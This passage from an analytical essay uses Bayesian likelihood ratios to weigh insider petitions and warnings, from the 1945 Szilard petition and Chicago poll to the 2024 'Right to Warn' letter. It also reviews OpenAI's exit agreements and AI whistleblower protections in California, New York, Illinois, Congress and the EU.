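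These experiments measure how much an audience's views change. How much they should change depends on how often insiders sign when the danger is real compared with when it is not.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares those two frequencies. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, combines it with the odds that the reader gave the claim beforehand:

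posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose an outsider thinks a company's product has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an employee would sign a warning with probability 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.10 if it is not. The likelihood ratio for a signature is 3, so one signature turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. The likelihood ratio for not signing is 0.70 divided by 0.90, or about 0.78, so an employee's refusal to sign lowers the outsider's estimate from 10% to 8%.

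Now suppose the company threatens to punish anyone who signs, and the probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.01. The ratio for a signature rises to 6, and one signature raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 40%. Silence has a ratio of about 0.95 and lowers the estimate only to 9.5%. Hardly anyone would sign in either case, so the outsider learns almost nothing from a particular employee's silence.

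| Invented workforce | Signs if danger is real | Signs if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes, after a signature | 10% becomes, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 25% | 8.0% |
| Threat that mostly deters the unconvinced | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 | 40% | 9.5% |
| Threat that deters everyone equally | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | 25% | 9.6% |
| Staff who were already worried when they joined | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 12% | 8.2% |

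The threat makes a signature stronger evidence only if it deters unconvinced employees more than convinced ones. In the second row, it cuts false alarms tenfold and justified warnings fivefold. In the third row, it cuts both fivefold, so a signature is no stronger as evidence than it was without the threat. People with strong convictions probably take more risks, which makes the second row more plausible. But the employees with the best evidence are often senior and have the most pay and shares to lose, so a threat could silence them first.

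A threat of punishment can make each signature more credible and still leave outsiders knowing less. Suppose the danger is real and 100 employees decide independently whether to sign. Without a threat, about 30 sign, and the combined likelihood ratio for 30 signatures and 70 silences is 3³⁰ × (7/9)⁷⁰, or roughly 4.7 million. With the threat, only about 6 sign, and the combined ratio is about 360. A company that wants to hide a danger therefore has a reason to punish signers, even though each remaining signature is stronger evidence.

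The rise from 10% to 25% also assumes that the outsider picked the employee before checking whether that person had signed. Newspapers instead report on whoever signed. Without a threat, the chance that at least one of 100 employees signs is above 99.9% whether or not the danger is real, so the news that "an employee" has signed a warning is almost no evidence of danger. Under the threat, the chance is 99.8% if the danger is real and 63% if it is not, a ratio of about 1.6, which raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to only 15%.

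### What weakens the inference

Signatures can be weaker evidence of a danger when employees influence each other's decisions to sign. Treating 30 signatures as independent gives odds of millions to one in favour of a danger, which no sensible reader would accept. Gest recalled meetings at Chicago and Oak Ridge, well before the first atomic test, at which scientists discussed the future of atomic energy and its politics, and the petition grew out of them. In the invented company, if three employees sign independently, the outsider's estimate of the probability of a danger rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. If the first signer persuaded the other two, and they would have followed him whether or not there was a danger, it stays at 25% after the first signature.

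Talking with colleagues can also make signatures more informative. The Army had divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, and people who each knew one part could learn more by comparing notes. The benefit depends on whether colleagues exchanged facts or only enthusiasm, which a list of names doesn't reveal. The more a petition such as "We Will Not Be Divided" succeeds in its aim of creating common knowledge, the more its later signers are responding to the earlier ones, and the less their names add as separate evidence about the danger.

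Companies also hire some people because those people worry. A safety researcher at an AI company may have taken the job out of fear of advanced AI, and would be fairly likely to sign a warning whatever the company's tests showed. In the last row of the table, worried staff sign often, and a signature raises the outsider's estimate only from 10% to 12%. But safety researchers also see the tests. A salesperson's signature would be more surprising but would usually rest on less knowledge. The most informative signer is probably someone with a technical job close to the danger who joined without strong views about it, but outsiders can rarely identify that person from a name and an employer.

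An employee who has lost a promotion or quarreled with a manager has a reason to sign even if nothing is wrong. But an employee who warned about a danger, lost the argument and resigned will look just as aggrieved, so a reader who dismisses every bitter former employee will miss some of the best-informed warnings. It helps to know whether the person raised the concern before the quarrel, and a dated memo is better evidence of that than the person's later account.

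An insider may also lack the knowledge to judge a petition's claim. Teller took a strict view of this limit in his reply to Szilard. He thought that responsibility for using the bomb had to pass to the people as a whole, who would first have to be told the facts, and he felt entitled to act only to lift the secrecy about the broad issues. By the same reasoning, a physicist's signature has a high likelihood ratio for the claim that one bomb can destroy a city, because a physicist would know, but a ratio much closer to 1 for the claim that Japan would surrender if it knew the terms.

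The Franck committee warned that secrecy would soon fail. That warning rested mostly on physics, which its members knew well, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The committee also claimed that a surprise attack would cost America the trust of other nations, but this was a political forecast that its members had no special advantage in making. A reader should give the two claims different weights, even though the same seven people made them.

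### How many people could have signed

The arithmetic above also shows why the size of the workforce matters. If staff at the invented company face no threat and decide independently, a petition is evidence that the danger is real only when more than about 19% of them sign. Below that, the missing signatures are stronger evidence against the danger than the signatures are for it. Under the threat, the break-even point falls to about 3%. A petition signed by 4% of staff could therefore be evidence for or against the danger, depending on how frightened the staff were.

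| Letter | Signers | People who might have signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard petition, 17 July 1945 | 70 | 225 to 250 Met Lab scientists | About 30% |
| Google letter on Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 85,000 employees of Google's parent company | About 5% |
| Right to warn, 2024 | 4 current OpenAI employees | At least 770 OpenAI employees | About 0.5% or less |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | Well over 150,000 employees of Google's parent company and OpenAI | Under 1% |
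| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,324 by 2 August | Staff of the frontier AI companies | About 4%, by Trask's tally |

These shares are crude. Most Google employees in 2018 knew nothing about Maven until colleagues told them, so the relevant workforce was the much smaller group who understood the contract. The right-to-warn letter's nine other signers were former OpenAI employees or past or present employees elsewhere, and nobody publishes a count of former employees. The Met Lab's 70 signers included technicians and two soldiers, who may not belong in a count of scientists.

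A low share may also mean that few people saw the letter, and a missing signature is not evidence if the person never had the chance to sign. Szilard asked the colleagues who received his covering letter to give every member of their groups an opportunity to sign. If they had done so and someone had recorded how many refused, the number of signatures would have been much easier to interpret.

### The Chicago poll of July 1945

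A poll gives a better check on whether the Met Lab signers spoke for their colleagues. In the same month as the petition, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory under him, to poll its scientists on how to use the bomb. Daniels (1945) wrote in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he took the questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of his preferred option in an envelope, and Daniels had every copy of the questions returned and destroyed.

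| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
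| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and refrain from using it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have read these answers both as support for using the bomb on a city and as opposition to it, and the votes can be grouped to support either reading. Options 1, 2 and 3 permit full use in the end, and 87% of voters chose one of them. Options 1 and 2 begin with a military use in Japan, and 61% chose one of those. This is roughly how Nichols could tell Groves that the scientists generally supported the existing plans. But options 2, 3 and 4 include a demonstration, and 83% chose one of them. Mitchell (2021) counts this way in *The First Nuclear Protest* when he writes that over 80% favoured a demonstration shot, and says that Groves suppressed the result. The two counts overlap because the 108 people who chose option 2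 or 3, 72% of the total, wanted a demonstration first and accepted full use later.

How to read the 69 votes for option 2 depends on what the voters thought a "military demonstration in Japan" was. They may have pictured an isolated naval base. The Interim Committee had recommended a "dual target", which JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes as a military installation or war plant surrounded by or next to homes. An official with that in mind could argue that Hiroshima was the demonstration and that the three days before Nagasaki gave Japan its renewed chance to surrender. This reading seems strained, because option 2 contrasts the demonstration with "full use", and destroying a city would seem to count as full use. But Daniels didn't define "military demonstration", and the voters could not explain their answers.

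The poll therefore gives only partial support to the petitioners. Szilard's 3 July draft closed by requesting that no atomic bombs be used in the present phase of the war, which is closest to options 4 and 5. Only 19 people chose those options, while 59 signed the draft, so at least 40 signers either didn't vote or voted for an option that allowed eventual use. Signing the draft and voting for such an option conflict less than they seem to, because the draft also left room for the country to reconsider if Japan refused public terms. The 17 July petition put that condition into the request itself, which fits option 3 fairly well. Options 3, 4 and 5 together drew 58 votes, so about 39% of voters opposed starting with a military attack. This supports Szilard's claim to speak for "at least a substantial minority". It would support a claim to speak for most of the laboratory only if the people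 who chose option 2 had in mind something much gentler than Hiroshima.

Someone can sign a petition without agreeing with all of it, because it is better than nothing, while a voter in a poll has to choose among several policies. The poll did not include the petition's main demand, that Japan first hear detailed surrender terms. But voters risked much less than signers, because they did not put their names on the envelope.

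The Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division did not take part in the poll. About two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted, which implies an electorate of around 225, though JF Ptak Science Books puts it at about 250. The section chiefs decided whom to ask and may have favoured people they trusted. The date is also uncertain. Daniels's memorandum gives Thursday 18 July, but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July would fit the calendar better and put the vote between Szilard's two drafts.

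The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the poll in February 1948, about fifteen years before the full petition first appeared in print. In the meantime, Americans could read that most of the Chicago scientists had accepted some use of the bomb, but not what seventy of them had asked Truman to do.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Szilard called the project's scientists "a sample of the population", but nobody in 1945 could ask the public the same questions without revealing the secret. Anthropic could do this for AI, and in August 2026 it asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups had very different expectations.

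| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the research, describes the somewhat different conditions under which the two groups answered. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic ran the staff poll itself, received 1,334 responses from across all departments and did not weight them. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% who did so on each question from the percentages.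 If the same range applies to the Nobel question, 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said yes. Staff had no "don't know" option but could skip questions. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, still less than half the staff figure.

Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer the staff poll. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so roughly a quarter responded. Nine in ten respondents expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. For the whole staff to be as doubtful as the public, the share among nonrespondents would have to be only about one in five. Nonresponse might exaggerate the gap between staff and public, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

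The gap has two obvious explanations, one a reason to trust insiders and the other a reason to doubt them. Staff build and use the most capable models every day, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to that experience. PyTorchKR notes that the two groups mostly agreed about what AI can do now, so the staff were not simply more impressed by everything. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they have a financial interest in its success. In the terms of the 1966 experiment, their forecasts of fast progress would count as speaking for their own interest.

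Near-unanimity makes this worse. Suppose 95% of staff would expect a Nobel-level discovery if it were coming, and 85% would expect it even if it weren't, because of who joins the company. One employee's belief then multiplies the odds of the discovery by only about 1.1, while one employee's doubt cuts them to a third. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that outsiders should pay particular attention to the 9% of Anthropic's respondents who did not expect the breakthrough, and to what they had seen.

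The survey also suggests a limit to insiders' knowledge. Staff differed greatly from the public on how capable AI would become, but reasoned about its effect on jobs in much the same way. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong. They also fed each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median respondent's answers implied 5.4% growth in American output in 2030 for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. An Anthropic engineer who warns of mass unemployment is therefore mainly giving evidence about what the models will be able to do, because the engineer seems to have much the same theory as everyone else about how that would affect employment.

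## What insiders are allowed to say: confidentiality terms and whistleblower law

An engineer's warning is better evidence if the engineer can say what the company's tests showed. A former employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call the company reckless but can't publish the test report that convinced him. If he has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, he can't publicly criticize the company either.

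### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was using both non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms on people who left. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), described an exit agreement that forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper said was likely worth millions of dollars.

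Secrecy made the agreement more effective because outsiders couldn't tell former OpenAI employees who had no complaints from those who had many complaints but had signed it. Former employees' silence was therefore almost no evidence that all was well at the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He probably meant his criticism, since he was willing to risk that much. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and he seems to have kept the equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

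OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to the Vox report the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his admission that the equity provision "should never have been something we had in any documents". Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he also said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had been unaware of it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them, but that would have been careless with so much of other people's money at stake.

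OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but that is also a weak defence. Departing employees had to decide whether to sign without knowing whether the company would carry out its threat, and it had no need to if they complied.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of them from the ban on criticism. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, speculated that the rest might include safety researchers, who would still be under contract and so unable to say that they had been left out. Outsiders had no good way to check this.

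### The letter of 4 June

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* twelve days after that message. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent AI scientists, endorsed the letter but did not sign it.

The signers began with the risks, which ranged from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They argued that AI companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, including how capable the systems are and how well the safeguards work. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, weak duties to share what they know with governments, and no duty to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively,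 staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be ignoring the problem. The signers wrote that whistleblower law is no substitute because it focuses on illegal acts, and governments did not yet regulate many of the dangers that worried them.

The legal part of this argument was right for most AI staff in 2024, but not all. California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of lawbreaking, and federal law mostly protects private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. New York's general law, however, already covered reports of dangers to public health and safety.

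Whether staff will hold a company to account is more doubtful. The signers wrote that special forms of corporate governance would not be enough, and OpenAI was a recent example. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the board left. According to Platformer, the vast majority of employees had threatened to quit unless he returned, and their equity stood to be worth millions in a more conventional company. So the people the signers presented as a check on OpenAI had mostly used their leverage to remove another check, the board. The signers could answer that they didn't need a watchful majority, because one well-placed employee with a document can be enough if that person is free to hand it over.

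The signers asked advanced AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
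3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take such concerns to the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The last commitment is the most radical, because it would excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signers limited it by accepting that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public, which gave companies a reason to build the process quickly.

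The signers did not explain who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee who raises a concern and loses the argument may sincerely think the process failed, while the board thinks it worked and reached a different answer. A company that accepted the commitment as written would give up control over its secrets without knowing how often staff would use the exception. An independent organisation could settle such disputes. The signers' second demand asked for one to hear concerns, but did not give it the job of ruling on disputes.

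### The missing details

OpenAI's spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep talking to governments and civil society. OpenAI also created an anonymous hotline for employees. The company did not accept or reject any of the four commitments in its statement.

Casey Newton, who criticised the letter in Platformer, sympathised with insiders who warn of problems that haven't happened yet. But he found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the *Times* article, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Newton acknowledged that the signers' agreements might forbid them to say more.

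The reply was strong in early May 2024, when most people who had left OpenAI could not criticise it at all. It was weaker by the time of the letter, because OpenAI had released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Kokotajlo had never accepted those terms, so if they had been the main obstacle, he should have had more to say than the others. The reply still holds for company secrets, because the change covered criticism and equity and did not allow anyone to publish the internal test results or memos that would have made the charges specific. The change also did little for the four signers who still worked at OpenAI.

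Newton also complained that people who sign such letters say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality agreements do not explain this, because nobody needs confidential information to describe a good safety test or a sensible condition for releasing a model. On the day the letter was published, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers. Newton preferred that paper, although he thought its hypotheses were just as untestable. The signers could fairly say that their letter was about the right to speak, but the agreements did not prevent them from writing a safety plan as well.

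After more than two years, outsiders might expect former staff to have used their freedom to speak, and might doubt them if they have given few details. New whistleblower laws make that inference less reliable, because a lawful report to the authorities can stay secret, and the letter's critics and the public may never see the insiders' best evidence.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, is the first state law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI companies. The state enacted it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

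SB 53 protects any employee who reports that a developer has broken the law. It protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only when they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills someone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. The term might include only a few members of a safety team, or it could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can lead to such an incident. A court may have to decide, and until then employees will not know for certain whether they are covered.

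Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to attack models to find flaws. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The Institute sees one advantage in covering a narrow group, since its reports should be better informed. That is true on average, but people whose jobs have nothing to do with safety can also come across a danger in their work.

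The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. But few people can say whether an unfamiliar failure would injure 40 people or 60, and the Institute expects this uncertainty to deter some employees from reporting.

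A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that companies may not adopt or enforce any contract that prevents such reports. This rule would have made the OpenAI agreement unenforceable against a covered employee who took a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. It would not have helped the same employee speak to a newspaper, because the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. The Institute also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

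Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, a report is not shared with any officer or director it accuses.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for one with revenue above $500 million. Other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can also recover lawyers' fees, according to the California Legislature's digest. For someone with valuable equity, the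 damages could be far larger than the fine.

The law is vaguer about what happens after a report. The Institute points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The state's public-records law does not apply to the reports, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports with identifying details removed. Until the first summary appears, the public cannot tell how many reports, if any, insiders have made under the law.

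### New York and Illinois

New York nearly gave AI staff broader protection than California does. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who took safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that an amended version signed on 27 March 2026 removed the whole section. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

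New York's general whistleblower law still protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Unlike SB 53, it covers contractors and has no minimum number of victims. This makes the loss of the special section less important, and for many dangers an AI engineer in New York is better protected than one in San Francisco.

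Illinois's governor signed the state's AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois and California require the same anonymous reporting process, with the same monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's process as an improvement. Illinois does make a smaller improvement by letting covered employees report a catastrophic risk to the state agency that collects companies' incident reports, and use the attorney general's workplace hotline to do it. In California, the office that collects incident reports cannot receive an employee's warning under SB 53 unless the company has also broken the law.

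Illinois is weaker on enforcement. The text passed by the General Assembly allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, but not for retaliation against staff. The act also does not create a right to sue. An employee fired for making a protected report would have to rely on other law, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

### Congress

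U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. Sayidali and colleagues regard it as the strongest proposal so far, mainly because it would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if no law was broken. Federal whistleblower law has applied this standard to government employees for decades. The bill would also stop companies from requiring staff to take whistleblowing disputes to private arbitration.

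The bill has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter of support from 22 groups to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. LegiSletter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was referred to Cassidy's committee on the day Grassley introduced it and has had no action since. It lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still fighting over other parts of the defence bill on 12 November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The defence bill gives the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress passes one every year.

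A separate proposal, the draft Great American AI Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, could leave some employees worse off. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would make the leading state rules against retaliation national standards. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the proposal with the state laws and finds that the draft protects reports of violations of federal AI laws but omits the states' requirements for an anonymous reporting process and a notice of employees' rights.

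The draft would also suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The Forum expects this to affect SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois most. It is unclear whether the suspension would cover SB 53's whistleblower chapter, because a company could argue that the chapter regulates AI development and an employee could argue that it regulates employment. If the company won, staff would lose the right to report catastrophic risks that break no law and gain only a right to report violations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it suspends state laws.

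### The European Union

The EU protects AI whistleblowers through its general whistleblower directive of 2019 rather than a separate law. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. The act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. Each member country carries out the directive through its own legislation, so the details vary.

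The directive protects more people than SB 53. It covers contractors and former staff, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it extends to family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. Workers can report inside the company or go directly to an authority, and an employment contract cannot waive these rights. They can also go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the letter's fourth demand. But the directive covers only breaches of the rules, including acts that defeat their purpose, and an employee in California could probably not use it against an American employer.

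### A dangerous but lawful release

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company in San Francisco works on making a new model run faster. While doing this, she sees internal tests in which the model, on a user's instructions, breaks into the kind of software that hospitals use. The company's published safety plan allows it to release such a model, and its public report describes the tests truthfully. Managers decide to release the model the following week. The engineer believes that criminals will use it to shut down hospitals and that patients will die, but she has found nothing illegal.

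She may speak to her manager, like anyone else at the company. The table shows whether a law protects her if the company then punishes her, or if she takes the matter further. It also shows what would change if she worked in another place, or if Congress passed one of the bills.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Whom she could tell with protection | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Nobody | Covers only breaches of law |
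| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Human criminals would direct the attacks, so this is not a "catastrophic risk" |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Nobody | Follows California's definition closely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Nobody | Amended version has no whistleblower section |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Her supervisor or a public body | Does not cover the press |
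| Existing federal law | In force | Probably nobody | Private employees need a particular kind of wrongdoing to report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | Her managers or government bodies | Does not cover the press |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Nobody | Covers only violations of federal AI laws |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force from August 2026 | The company, an authority and sometimes the public | Only if she has reason to suspect a breach |

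Her job probably doesn't make her a covered employee under SB 53, and the law leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however many people they harm. Because of this exclusion, even the company's head of safety, who is certainly covered, would have no more protection than she does for reporting this danger to the attorney general.

In Europe, the release might be unlawful. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Because this duty is broad, an engineer in Paris who reasonably believed that the company had not done enough about the hospital attacks could report a suspected breach, even if a regulator later decided that the company had complied. An engineer in California would have nothing to report as long as the company followed its own published plan, which is mostly what the law there requires.

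Small changes in the facts would improve her position in California. If the model had broken into hospital software without anyone directing it, and she could reasonably expect more than 50 serious injuries from one incident, its behavior could count as a catastrophic risk. She could then report it to the attorney general, provided her job made her a covered employee. If the company had misled the public about the tests, it would probably have broken SB 53, and she could report that whatever her job was. A contractor who saw the same results could rely on neither rule.

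She could not safely give the test results to a journalist in any of the American versions. Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the company could also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, she could resign and say publicly that the model was dangerous, but she would have to leave out the evidence. Readers would then make the same complaint that Newton made about the letter in 2024.

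Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An alarmed employee who published test results showing how to break into hospital software could cause the attacks she feared. That is a good reason to send her to a regulator first, but it doesn't justify leaving her without legal protection when she goes to one.

### The four demands in late 2026

Before the letter came out, OpenAI had largely met the demand about non-disparagement by releasing most former staff from those terms and promising not to cancel vested equity. But these were company promises, not legal requirements. California and Illinois forbid contracts that stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers to the authorities, but neither state's AI law forbids a company from paying departing employees not to speak to the press.

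Of the insiders' demands, lawmakers have done the most to meet the one for anonymous reporting. OpenAI set up its hotline in 2024, and California now requires every large frontier developer to have an internal process for anonymous reports. It is unclear how many companies this covers. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as a publicly known example. Others may have crossed the computing-power threshold since, but companies don't always publish how much they use.

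These channels also fall short of what the signers asked for. They wanted a process that employees could verify was anonymous, but SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the person behind a report. If only a small safety team may use the channel, the company may be able to guess who reported. The state laws also do not provide an independent expert organisation that staff can approach. In September 2026 OpenAI signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with independent evaluators (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). But a company's choice to work with an evaluator does not by itself let employees contact that evaluator without permission.

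A statute cannot mandate a culture of open criticism, and the evidence on whether companies have met this demand is mixed. The companies welcomed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, but that autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. A company may be happy for staff to sign a general letter about the industry but still object when they discuss its own affairs with outsiders, which is the kind of openness the 2024 signers had asked for.

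The signers wanted protection for staff who publish confidential information when other processes have failed. No American law written for AI provides it, and neither the federal bill nor the draft would. Internal channels may have made that protection harder to argue for, because the signers agreed that staff should start with an adequate process where one existed, and a company can now point to the process that California requires. But if the company investigates a report, sends the employee her monthly updates and releases the model anyway, she has no protected way to tell the public why she objected.

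## Anonymous signatures and how they are verified

An employee without legal protection can still sign a public warning anonymously. Six of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 withheld their names, including four of the five who still worked at an AI company and two of the eight who had left. The four anonymous current employees all worked at OpenAI. The fifth current employee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

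With only thirteen signers, some of this pattern could be luck. If current and former employees were equally likely to sign anonymously, at least four of the six anonymous signers would be among the five current employees about 9% of the time. Fear of the employer is the more natural explanation, and the signers themselves wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". The two anonymous former employees may have still owned shares or hoped to work for another AI company.

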